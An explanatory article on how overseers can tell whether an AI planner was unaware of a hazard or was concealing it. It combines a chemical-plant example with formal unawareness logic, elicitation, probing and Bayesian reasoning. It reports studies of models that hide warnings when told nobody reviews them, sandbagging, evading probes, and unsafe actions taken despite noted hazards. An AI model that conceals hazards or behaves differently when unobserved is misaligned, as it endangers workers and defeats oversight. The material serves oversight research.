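# Verifying whether an AI system is unaware of a hazard

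## Why an overseer needs to know what a system does not know

To verify unawareness, an overseer (a person, a team or another system) must establish that an AI system did not know of a danger when it acted or stayed silent. This is difficult because a system that lacked the information can behave identically to one that withheld it. The distinction matters because the two cases need different treatment.

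Suppose that an AI plans maintenance at a chemical plant and schedules welding beside valve 7. Valve 7 leaks flammable gas. The overseer knows of the leak from a technician, and the plan contains no warning. The leak is a hazard, meaning a fact about the world that makes some action dangerous. (The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which *AI Hazard Management* (2023) relies, has a broader definition: a potential source of harm.)

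Cancelling the weld is easy. Deciding what to do about the planner is harder, because four explanations fit its silence:

- The planner never had the information. The technician told the overseer, and nobody entered the leak in the maintenance log.
- It had the pieces but did not connect them. The log lists a leak at "V-007", the work order names only "pump bay C", and a site drawing shows that these are the same spot.
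- It believed the valve was sound. It looked into the matter, found last year's inspection certificate and concluded that there was no leak.
- It knew of the leak and kept quiet.

A planner without the information is unaware of the leak, meaning it neither knows of the leak nor considers that there might be one. A planner that had access to all the information it needed but failed to put it together is usually unaware too. A planner that relied on the old certificate has a false belief, because it considered a leak and wrongly ruled it out. A planner that knows of the leak but acts as if it doesn't is concealing what it knows.

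### Where a language model's knowledge sits

Planners of this kind typically run on a language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Facts that recur in the training text leave a trace in those weights. A model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest", an example from *Memory vs. Context?* by Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits of knowledge per weight, which would give a model with eight billion weights room for roughly two gigabytes of facts. That is plenty for general chemistry, but it does not help with a leak that started last week at one plant, after the weights were fixed.

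News of that kind has to come from the input, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, sensor readings and files. Many systems also search an outside store of documents and add what they find to the input. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes this technique, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. To warn about valve 7, the planner needs to know from its weights that welding ignites gas and from the input that gas is escaping.

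The two sources can also disagree. Fouilhé and his co-authors gave 31 models prompts that state a falsehood, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then ask for the capital. On average, the models answered from memory about 30% of the time and otherwise mostly followed the prompt. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, and rewording the question could change the result by tens of percentage points. So an overseer who finds the leak report in the planner's input knows that the information was available to the planner, but not whether the planner used it.

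### What each explanation calls for

If no report reached the planner, the fault lies in the plant's data, and the obvious fix is to connect the maintenance log. Training the planner to be more candid would not help with valve 7, although a planner that requested a gas reading before any welding would have caught the leak without a report. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) distinguishes between an input that lacks the necessary information and a model that cannot use what the input contains. It cites earlier work in which language models could often classify whether an input was sufficient. A plant could run such a check before it accepts a plan.

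A planner that already has the relevant facts may fail to combine them, and more data will not fix that. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in *ImplicitHop* with questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, which require a model to combine two facts. They kept only questions for which the model could state each fact separately. With written reasoning switched off, the three models they report in most detail combined two remembered facts only 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt stated the facts, the same models combined two without error and three at least 94% of the time. One reason may be the order of the network's internal steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes studies in which a model retrieved the linking fact correctly but its later layers did not use it. The remedy is to give the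 planner the leak report, the drawing and the work order together and let it reason in writing. The *ImplicitHop* percentages probably overstate the problem for a planner that already reasons this way.

A second check can also bring out knowledge that a system has but fails to apply. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models released between 2023 and early 2025 on the same risky situations in three forms. The models recognised the risk over 98% of the time in an abstract description and 60–88% of the time in a full record of the actions, but they behaved safely in only 5–26% of cases when they had to act themselves. When a second instance of the same model reviewed each proposed action from an abstract summary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of safe runs rose from 18% to 80%. Such a reviewer would not help at the plant if the leak was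 missing from the log, because the second instance would lack the same fact as the first.

Someone has to correct a false belief at its source and find out why the planner gave the certificate more weight than the other evidence. How hard this is may depend on where the belief came from. Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false facts in models and tested whether the models applied them in related contexts and held to them under challenge. The models did not deeply believe facts supplied only in a prompt, but training on invented documents that treated a fact as true often produced beliefs that behaved much like real knowledge. These results suggest that a false belief based on a certificate in the planner's input should be fairly easy to correct, and a mistaken engineering rule learned in training much harder. "Belief" is a loose term here. Sutradhar and Roger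 (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use it to mean that a model behaves as if the fact were true. They also take readings from inside the network, because behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes a fact or has merely learned to act on it.

If the planner is concealing hazards, a better data feed would make the problem worse by giving it more to conceal. The overseer would instead have to change how developers train the planner, restrict what it can do unsupervised, and check earlier plans for other omissions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model built to conceal hazards. It leaves out warnings about clear dangers when its instructions state that nobody reviews its replies, and gives them otherwise. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish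 it from a control model that always warns. The experiment is evidence that ordinary testing can miss such a habit, but not of how often the habit arises by itself, because the researchers put it there on purpose.

### When the question arises

Before deployment, a developer may argue that a system is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument. To make this argument, testers list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. They then design proxy tasks that any system capable of causing one should be able to do, and show that the system fails them even after further training to bring out its abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety arguments to take this form.

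Some of these arguments rest on what a system does not know. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do severe harm through hidden aims only if it had both great skill at stealth and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances), and that it lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found the argument unpersuasive. It concluded that the cited literature supports treating situational awareness as a matter of degree that bears on safety, but does not establish the "basic" level as the minimum for severe harm. It also pointed out that developers are working to add many of the capabilities the argument needs to be absent, because they make products more useful. Similarly, an engineer at the plant might claim that the planner cannot defeat the gas alarms because it has never seen their wiring,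 but that claim would no longer hold once somebody uploaded the diagram.

When a system does not warn of a hazard during operation, an overseer needs to know whether the system was unaware of it. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six recent models harmless instructions in scenes that contained a hazard, such as a request to refrigerate some items when one of them was a *Salmonella* culture. In 73% of the episodes that ended in the dangerous action, the models had flagged the hazard beforehand. One model noted in its reasoning that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention the gas in its final report, and then poured the bleach. Ignorance does not explain that case, and concealment fits poorly because the model intended to report the gas.

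Alt's silent cases are harder to interpret. When the models controlled a robot one step at a time, 32% of the unsafe episodes contained no mention of the hazard, compared with 3% when they gave a single answer. The input always included the clue, so missing information is an unlikely explanation, unless a model could not make out a camera image. The other three explanations remain open. Incomplete records may explain part of the difference, because Alt's classifier saw only the text up to the dangerous step and some models returned almost no reasoning.

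A system can be generally competent, or good at judging single steps, and still make unsafe plans. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), the best planner of 23 models failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one on 28.3%. Several models in *CAPSafe* (2026) caught more than 91% of unsafe individual actions but still had trouble keeping whole plans safe.

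After harm occurs, whether the system knew of the hazard becomes a question for an inquiry, as it did in 2026 when Claude models attacked real organisations during what they had been told were simulations. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that a developer cannot plead ignorance of risks identified in its own system's logs. It also argues that the developer should be treated as knowing about any risk reflected in the training data. The argument from logs could decide the valve 7 case, but the argument from training data covers only the general danger of welding near gas, since no training text described this leak.

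Reading the logs is slow, and language models have so far done it badly. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of AI agents into ten types, including input that lacked essential information, relevant history that the agent overlooked, misleading information that it relied on, and actions that contradicted its own reasoning. These four are close to the four explanations of the planner's silence. Among the models asked to name the type of failure, GPT-5.1 did best, and it was right 18% of the time. The paper's own method did considerably better. It converts the log into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, then checks for each type of failure separately. None of the ten types is concealment, which would be hard to detect in a log written by the system doing the concealing.

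### Knowledge of a hazard and dangerous knowledge

The overseer wants the planner to know about valve 7, but developers do not want models to have dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Some developers train models to remove such knowledge. The distinction between knowledge a system should have and knowledge it should lack holds for most purposes, but it is not sharp, because a hostile planner could use the leak to cause an explosion.

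They share a problem of proof. Dingeto (2026) points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that a wrong answer may look the same whether the model is withholding the right one or never had it. Nobody has a set of planners, some of which certainly knew about valve 7, on which to test a method for telling the two apart. Research on dangerous knowledge helps the overseer at the plant because it supplies cases in which the truth is known in advance. Researchers can train one copy of a model to hide an answer and another to lose it, then see whether a method distinguishes the copies.

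The results carry over only in part, because weapons knowledge is stored mainly in the model's weights, while knowledge of the leak comes from the input, perhaps from a single line of a long log. A method that detects weapons knowledge would need to be tested again on knowledge of the leak.

### Ways of looking for knowledge

The easiest check is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers or acts. If the leak appears in the planner's chain of thought, the overseer can rule out missing information. Its absence is only weak evidence that the planner was unaware of the leak, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

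Elicitation is any attempt to make a system show what it knows, by prompting, incentives or further training. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested automated auditors on models that researchers had trained to keep a secret. In two of the set-ups, the auditors succeeded very often by writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Kane and colleagues included the same technique among their ten adversarial prompts, but it failed. Further training is a stronger tool, but it may teach the model what the overseer is trying to detect. Kane and colleagues therefore let training change only a small part of the model, often around 5%. Under that limit, the model with a hidden habit of omitting warnings learned the general habit faster than the control did. Their method is for detecting habits, and it is unclear whether it also works for single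 facts.

An overseer with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a simple classifier or direction that reads particular information from these activations. Dingeto built one for multiple-choice questions. He recorded the activations at the end of each answer option and computed the average difference between correct and incorrect options on questions the model could answer. On a new question, the probe picks the option furthest along this difference as the one the model recognises. When eight models were prompted to answer against what they knew, the probe still picked the correct option 70–87% of the time. On questions the models did not know, its accuracy was 28–40%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer can defeat the probe by training a model to evade it.

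Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. After unlearning, the score from Dingeto's probe dropped to about its level on questions the model had never been able to answer, as if the knowledge had really been removed. But other researchers have recovered much of the lost ability with a little further training.

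## What it means to be unaware of a hazard

A planner that does not know whether valve 7 leaks may still be aware that it could. If it writes "condition of valve 7 unknown, take a gas reading before welding", it is uncertain, and it knows that it does not know whether gas is escaping. An unaware planner would not request the reading, because it never considered a leak. A planner with a false belief, like the one that trusted last year's certificate, did consider whether there was a leak. The planner that never connected its documents is the hardest to classify, because whether it counts as unaware depends on which fact is meant.

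In everyday speech, "aware" often means "knowing", as when a driver is aware of a red light. Formal work uses the word more loosely: an agent is aware of a leak if it has the possibility in mind, whether or not it knows if there is a leak. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) adds unawareness to economists' distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, an agent can list everything relevant that might happen and assign each item a probability. Under ambiguity, it can still write the list but has trouble assigning the probabilities. Under unawareness, the list is missing something. A planner that puts the chance of a leak at 1% is therefore aware of the possibility, however wrong that estimate may be.

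### The formal definition

Computer scientists and economists have formally defined unawareness in different ways. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, explains their 1988 version of the logic. The modeller specifies which set of sentences each agent is aware of. An agent explicitly knows a sentence if the sentence is in that set and is true in every situation the agent considers possible. If the sentence is true in all those situations but is not in the set, the agent knows it only implicitly.

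Economists more often use a definition that needs no such set. Modica and Rustichini introduced it in 1994, and Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, build on it. Let E be an event such as "valve 7 leaks", let K(E) stand for the agent knowing E, and let ¬ mean "not". The agent is unaware of E, written U(E), when it does not know E and does not know that it does not know E:

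U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E)

Under a symmetry condition, an agent is aware of an event exactly when it is aware of the opposite event. This helps to separate unawareness from false belief. A planner that notes "valve 7 is sound" must also be aware that the valve could leak, even if the note is wrong, unless the note is boilerplate from a template.

Modica and Rustichini's logic cannot represent false belief, because whatever an agent knows in it is true. They leave a version based on belief as an open question. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) mention a rival approach by Ewerhart, in which an unaware agent believes that the event is false. They point out that this conflicts with the other formal approaches. Ewerhart's approach would also merge two of the cases that an overseer most needs to tell apart: the planner with no thought of a leak and the planner with the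 old certificate.

These definitions don't depend on what an agent reports, so a planner that conceals the leak has the same knowledge as one that reports it. The formal theory therefore describes the state an overseer wants to verify but includes no test for it.

### The Dekel–Lipman–Rustichini theorem

The usual economic model of knowledge starts from a set Ω of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is the set of states in which it is true. K(E) then becomes the set of states in which the agent knows E, U(E) the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ the remaining states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether such a model can contain an unaware agent at all. They required three things of unawareness:

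- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent that is unaware of the leak does not know of it, and does not know that it does not know.
- KU introspection: KU(E) = ∅. In no state does the agent know that it is unaware of the leak.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ UU(E). An agent that is unaware of the leak is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models also assume that the agent knows every tautology, such as "valve 7 leaks or it does not". A tautology is true in every state, so as an event it is simply Ω, and the assumption reads K(Ω) = Ω. Its name is necessitation. The result follows in four steps:

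```
U(E) ⊆ UU(E)       by AU introspection
     ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E)    by plausibility, applied to the event U(E)
     = ¬K(Ω)       by KU introspection: KU(E) = ∅, so ¬KU(E) = Ω
     = ∅           by necessitation: K(Ω) = Ω
```

KU introspection makes the statement "the planner does not know that it is unaware of the leak" true in every state. A planner that knows whatever is true in every state must therefore know this statement. But the other two axioms prevent a planner that is unaware of the leak from knowing it. So there is no state in which the planner is unaware of the leak, and because the same argument applies to any event E, the planner cannot be unaware of anything.

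Weaker assumptions do not help much. If monotonicity (an agent that knows E also knows whatever E implies) replaces necessitation, an agent unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also try the mild requirement that an agent aware of a claim knows the obvious tautologies about it. Under that requirement, an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

Their own example shows how a model can seem to capture unawareness and still fail. The dog barks if a human breaks in, and the cat howls if a dog does. One night both animals are quiet. Sherlock Holmes concludes that nobody broke in, but Watson does not notice that the silence means anything, so he still considers all three states possible (a human intruder, a dog intruder or no intruder). He does not know that a human broke in, and he does not know that he does not know it, so he seems to be unaware of a human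 intruder. However, he is unaware of one only in the state with no intruder, and the model makes him aware of that state. He would therefore be aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder, which violates AU introspection. The example also counts against using Modica and Rustichini's two levels of not knowing as a full definition. For the event "somebody broke in", Watson lacks knowledge at both levels, but at the third level he knows that he does not know that he does not know.

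Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the standard model's use of the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent is unaware of something, its descriptions should be less complete than the analyst's. An overseer makes the same mistake when it assumes that the planner considered every possibility the overseer did, and so takes the planner's silence about a leak as a judgement that a leak was unlikely.

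Not everyone accepts that the theorem rules out standard models. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that it needs the axioms to hold in every state, including states that serve only to describe what the agent considers possible. They construct a three-state model in which the axioms hold in the actual state and the agent is still unaware of something. In this model, however, the agent must consider possible a state in which it knows that it is unaware of a specific event. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, instead revises necessitation, arguing that an agent with real gaps in its awareness violates it anyway.

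### Models in which one agent sees more than another

Heifetz and colleagues replace the single set of states with several sets, called spaces, ordered by how much each can express. In the plant example, w means that somebody will weld in pump bay C tomorrow, and g means that gas is escaping there. The richest space has four states, one for each combination of w and g being true or false. A poorer space has two states, "w" and "not w", which contain nothing about gas. Another has only "g" and "not g", and the poorest has a single state with no facts in it. Projections link the spaces by removing facts, so a state in the richest space becomes a state in the space for w when the information about gas is removed.

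In each state, every agent has a set of states it considers possible, and that set may lie in a poorer space than the actual state. Suppose gas is escaping and the weld is going ahead. The overseer's set lies in the richest space. The planner's set contains only the state "w" from the poorer one, where "gas is escaping" is neither true nor false. So the planner does not know that gas is escaping. It also does not know that it does not know this, because "the planner does not know that gas is escaping" has no truth value in "w" either. Under Modica and Rustichini's definition, which the model adopts, these two gaps in knowledge make the planner unaware of the leak.

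In this model, the proof of the theorem fails at its third line. In a standard model, "the planner does not know that it is unaware of the leak" is true in every state, so the planner has to know it. In this model, it is true only in states that can express it, which the planner's states can't do. All three axioms therefore hold without contradiction. An agent in this model is aware of a leak exactly when it knows that there either is or is not one.

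The overseer can know that the planner is unaware, because the overseer's states record what the planner considers possible. It can also predict that the planner will schedule the weld, since nothing in "w" gives the planner a reason not to. The planner cannot reason about the overseer in the same way, because in the planner's own states nobody is thinking about gas.

Two parties can each be unaware of something the other knows. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm knows of a possible lawsuit and the buyer does not, while the buyer knows of a possible innovation and the owner does not. In Schipper's version, the firm is worth $100 per share, the lawsuit would lower that by $20, and the innovation would raise it by $20. Each party also knows that the other is missing something. Similarly, an overseer who knows about valve 7 may be unaware of a pressure fault that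 the planner found in a sensor log. The overseer can check whether the planner is unaware of a hazard only if the overseer has thought of that hazard itself.

Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, interpret Fagin and Halpern's models as describing agents from the outside, and models with several spaces as able to represent each agent's own view. An overseer who only wants to record what the planner is aware of could use either kind of model. But to predict what the planner expects other people to do, the overseer needs one that can represent the planner's own view.

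### What a system can report and what a question gives away

KU introspection, the principle that an agent cannot know it is unaware of a specific proposition, limits what a system can report about itself. No system can truthfully state "I am unaware of the leak at valve 7", because composing that sentence requires being aware of the leak. A system could still believe the sentence, however. *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott, 2018) describes a man who wrongly believes he is unaware of a proposition he has thought about at length, because philosophers and psychologists have persuaded him that all talk of being aware of propositions is mistaken. A language model might likewise misreport its awareness without intending to deceive.

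The limit applies only to the particular hazard. *Unawareness* and the theorem paper both allow an agent to know that it is unaware of something, and *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) provides a logic for this that also covers an agent unsure whether it is unaware of anything. The planner could write "the log for bay C may be incomplete, so test the air before welding" without any idea that valve 7 is the problem. Following that instruction would prevent the explosion. But if the planner attached the same sentence to every plan, the overseer could not tell from it what the planner had missed.

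The planner can also report on the past. "I had not considered a leak until you mentioned it" may well be true, but a planner that was concealing the leak could write the same thing.

Asking the planner about a hazard creates a related problem for the overseer. The question "Is valve 7 leaking?" makes the planner consider the leak, so it is no longer unaware of it, even if it was before. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor fifty years before their paper who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS, meaning that she did not foresee such a disease. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. Similarly, if the planner answers "I don't know", that describes its state after the question and does not show whether it had considered the leak while planning.

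A question can end inattention more easily than it can supply a missing concept. Fritz and Lederman discuss Inspector Gregory, who overlooks that the dog did nothing in the night. When Holmes points this out, Gregory understands at once because he already has every concept he needs. The planner is usually in the same position, since it can handle the words "valve", "leak" and "gas". If the hazard were a compound invented after the planner's training, the question would give the planner little more than a name.

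Questions can still be useful. If the planner replies that a technician reported the leak on Tuesday, and the question didn't mention this, then the report had reached the planner. Questioning a copy of the planner leaves the original undisturbed, but the copy's answer still shows what the planner would find when asked rather than what it was considering. An open question such as "What could go wrong with this plan?" tells the planner less, but it still prompts the planner to look for hazards, and the planner may find the leak for the first time. To determine what state the planner was in when it scheduled the weld, the overseer needs the planner's written reasoning, choices or recorded activations from before any question was asked.

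### Stored, retrievable and active knowledge

Elliott finds four senses of "aware" in Fagin and Halpern's work. An agent may be able to entertain a possibility, may be attending to it, may have considered it in its reasoning, or may be able to derive it within a given time. He adopts the first. By that standard the planner is aware of the leak even if no report ever reached it, because it has the concepts needed to think of it. An overseer cares more about whether the planner attended to the leak or considered it, and Elliott argues that many of the usual axioms fit those senses badly unless the agent is idealised. The exact theorems therefore apply only in part to language models. The point about questions still holds, because naming a hazard directs attention to it as surely as it introduces a concept.

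For a learned system, it is more practical to ask whether knowledge of a hazard is stored, retrievable or active. Knowledge is stored if the system holds the information in its weights or its input. It is retrievable if the system can use the information after a stated amount of prompting, searching or further training. It is active if it enters into the reasoning or computation behind the current answer or action. A planner can store knowledge of a hazard and still be unaware of it in the sense that matters for its plan, because the knowledge is not active.

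Suppose the planner has read both the gas reading and the welding plan but never combines them. In Elliott's model, it would count as implicitly believing that the weld is dangerous, because the danger follows from its beliefs and it has the concepts to think of it. This is a fair account of the information the planner holds, but it doesn't describe well what the planner considered. Many formal models go further and treat an agent that is aware of each basic fact as aware of every statement built from those facts. Schipper questions this in *Awareness*, asking whether failing to connect thoughts is itself a feature of unawareness. The doubt seems justified for language models, since Detkov and colleagues found models that could state two facts separately but often failed to combine them.

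A description of unawareness is clearest when it names the missing fact. This planner knows about the gas and the weld but is unaware that they are in the same place. *Unawareness of Theorems* models a similar failure, in which an otherwise rational agent makes a mistake because it is unaware of a theorem. If the planner had considered whether the gas was near the weld and left the question open, it would have been uncertain rather than unaware.

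A planner that would recognise the hazard if asked is also unaware of it until somebody asks, because its knowledge is retrievable but inactive. A correct answer doesn't show the overseer whether the planner was already aware of the danger. The planner may have worked it out for the first time in response to the question, or it may have connected the facts earlier and kept quiet.

A hazard that the planner could have looked up may be recorded outside the system, for instance in a maintenance log that the planner can search. The planner is unaware of the leak until it finds the entry. Schipper notes that people searching online usually stop at the first satisfactory result and remain unaware of better ones further down. A planner that searches the log for the rules on welding permits may likewise stop before it reaches the leak report. The definition of unawareness does not settle whether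 the planner should have read on, which is a question about its diligence.

The last case is knowledge in the weights that no ordinary prompt retrieves. Suppose a training document described the toxic fumes that a certain gasket gives off when heated, but the planner never mentions them, however an engineer would word the prompt. Schipper mocks the idea of implicit knowledge that an agent cannot use by comparing it to Isaac Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but was unfortunately not aware of it. For the purpose of explaining the plan, Schipper is right, and the planner was unaware of the fumes. But this doesn't mean that the system lacks the information, because an unusual prompt or a little further training might bring it out. Schipper treats awareness as all or nothing, whereas Elliott allows degrees in all four senses he distinguishes. Degrees seem unavoidable here, because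 whether the knowledge counts as retrievable depends on how much effort one allows.

If a developer argues before deployment that a system is safe because it lacks some knowledge, the argument requires the strictest sense of "unaware". The knowledge must be missing from the weights, or too hard for any plausible user to retrieve, and the system must have no way to look it up. Showing that the knowledge stayed inactive during testing is not enough, because a hostile user can supply a prompt that activates it.

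During operation, the overseer mainly needs to know whether the planner's knowledge of the hazard was active when it produced its plan. If the knowledge was active and the plan contains no warning, the planner may be concealing the hazard. If it was not active, the overseer can choose a remedy by finding out whether the planner could have retrieved it. Asking the planner about gas before every weld, for example, would help most if the knowledge was retrievable.

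An inquiry after an accident has to establish separately whether the system knew of the hazard and whether it should have known. What the system was considering when it acted bears on the first question, and what it could have retrieved or looked up bears on the second. Interviewing the system afterwards mostly shows what it could have retrieved or looked up, because investigators have to mention the hazard to ask about it. A system that suspected the hazard and went ahead without checking was not unaware, and its conduct is closer to recklessness or wilful blindness.

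## What a wrong answer or a silence shows

A plan that does not mention valve 7 is weak evidence that the planner lacked the leak report, because a planner can have the report and still leave it out. The overseer learns more by asking for the condition of every valve in pump bay C. If the planner gives a wrong answer or says it has no information, what that failure shows depends on how likely it would be if the planner knew of the leak, compared with if it did not.

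For this comparison, a planner "knows" of the leak if the information is in its input or weights, whether or not that information was active when the planner wrote the plan.

### The limit of repeated questions

Four invented assumptions are enough for a worked example:

- Before any question, the probability that the planner knows of the leak is 50%.
- A planner that knows has a 10% chance of concealing the leak consistently, which means that it fails every question about it.
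- A planner that knows and is not concealing misses any one question 20% of the time, independently of the others.
- A planner that does not know always fails.

Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the planner knows after n failures in a row:

```
P(knows | n failures) = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^n) / (1.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^n)
```

One failure lowers the probability from 50% to 0.28/1.28, or about 22%. Five failures lower it to about 9.1%. Further failures barely lower it, because 0.2^n is already close to zero and the formula cannot fall below 0.1/1.1, or 1/11.

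| Failures | Knows and conceals | Knows, not concealing | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 7.8% | 14.1% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 3.2% | 88.0% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 90.9% |

Repeated questions identify planners that know of the leak and would eventually report it. They cannot rule out a consistent policy of concealment, because a planner with such a policy fails every question, just as an ignorant one does. As failures accumulate, the probability that the planner is ignorant rises, but so does the probability that it is concealing what it knows, from 5% to 9.1%.

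The floor depends on the first two assumptions. If p is the initial probability that the planner knows, and c is the probability that a planner that knows conceals consistently, the floor is pc / (pc + 1 − p). An overseer who has found the leak report in the planner's input might set p at 90%, which raises the floor to 47% if c stays at 10%. If p stays at 50% and c is 1%, the floor drops to about 1%. The overseer cannot learn c from the answers, so arguing that the planner is ignorant requires separate evidence about concealment. That evidence could perhaps come from inside the network, where Dingeto looked for signs that a model recognises an answer it withholds.

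The same arithmetic applies to the missing warning in the original plan. If a planner that knows about the hazard and is not concealing it omits the warning half the time, the omission alone lowers the probability that the planner knows from 50% to only 35%.

Under these assumptions a correct answer would show that the system knows about the hazard, but real systems can guess. An ignorant system choosing among four options is right about a quarter of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies a principle from clinical tests for feigned impairment: someone who scores well below chance must be recognising the right answers to avoid them. On 100 such questions, a score of 10 would therefore be strong evidence of knowledge, while a score near 25 would be much weaker evidence of ignorance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026)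 describes a pilot in which small models were told to underperform, and none of the 12 test cells scored significantly below chance. The method also needs many questions, and the overseer may have only one leak to ask about.

### When a system cannot find what it has stored

The assumption about misses is probably the least realistic of the four. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) distinguished wrong answers a model gives because it lacks the knowledge from those it gives despite having it. They found the second kind across models and datasets.

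*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to recall facts they have stored, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing piece. To test recall, they asked four questions without that context, two of them in reverse. A model may know, for example, that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without written reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. A model had to answer all four questions correctly to count as recalling a fact, so the miss rate on a single question would be lower. The leading models had stored almost as many rare facts as popular ones, but their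 recall of rare facts was lower, often by more than 25%.

A model can also miss the same answer every time it is asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each question from three models with seven to nine billion weights. They also trained a classifier to rank candidate answers using the models' internal states. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. If 10% of the planners that know of the hazard and are not concealing it repeatedly failed to mention it in this way, the floor in the worked example would rise from 9.1% to 16%.

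Both experiments tested facts stored in the model's weights. A planner should find it easier to report a leak that appears plainly in a short input, but it may overlook one line in a long log every time for the same reason.

### What stronger elicitation adds

Repeating the question tests only whether the planner missed the answer by chance, while rewording it tests whether the wording was the obstacle. For example, the overseer could ask which equipment in bay C is releasing gas instead of asking for the condition of each valve. Giving the planner time to reason tests whether it has stored the fact but could not recall it directly. With time to reason, the models Calderon and colleagues studied recovered 40–65% of such facts.

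A change in the answer after rewording does not by itself show what the system knows. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, used how much a model's answers varied across wordings to train a classifier to distinguish three kinds of question: those the model was expected to be able to answer, those with gaps it was expected to recognise, and those with gaps it was expected to miss. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

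An indirect question tests whether a system conceals a fact everywhere or only when asked about it directly. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes one model trained to give advice suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Its ordinary advice could reveal that knowledge. At the plant, the overseer might ask which bays need extra ventilation this week. If the planner picks bay C without giving a reason, it may well have information about gas there, though this is close to inferring knowledge from choices.

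An overseer can test whether a system keeps concealing what it knows when given a reason to disclose it, such as an instruction to be honest or a reward for reporting faults. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried honesty instructions on open models from Chinese developers, whose training makes them censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. This censorship was not created for research. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge. An instruction to be truthful helped one of the two models in the main experiments considerably more than the other.

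Further training can test whether a model still conceals information after its weights change. Developers could train the planner to report faults in other valves whose records they have checked. If it then reported the leak at valve 7, and the training material had never mentioned that valve, the planner must already have had the information. Casademunt and colleagues trained on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Across ten answers per question, their smaller model stated 26% of the facts on their list before this training and 73% after it. An overseer who had treated every fact missing from the first ten answers as unknown to the model would have been wrong about at least 47% of the list. Training on an ordinary chat dataset also made the answers more truthful, so part of the effect may come from weakening the censorship.

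The remaining 27% could be facts the model never learned, since the researchers compiled the list from another model's answers. It could equally be facts the model was still suppressing, since none of the techniques removed false answers altogether. Failed elicitation therefore shows only that this amount and kind of effort did not bring the knowledge out.

The bound can be useful. Let e be the probability that an elicitation effort would expose a planner that conceals consistently. If the effort fails, the floor in the worked example drops from 9.1% to 4.8% when e is 50%, and to about 1% when e is 90%. But the overseer has to estimate e from other systems, and such estimates may not transfer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the techniques that succeeded more than 90% of the time in two settings largely failed at first in the third, where a model hid a single word. They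 did notably better once the researchers asked for the word in another language. Anyone who had estimated e from the first two settings and stopped early in the third would have been far too confident that the model was hiding nothing. The overseer also cannot treat several failed techniques as independent evidence, because whatever makes one fail may make the others fail too.

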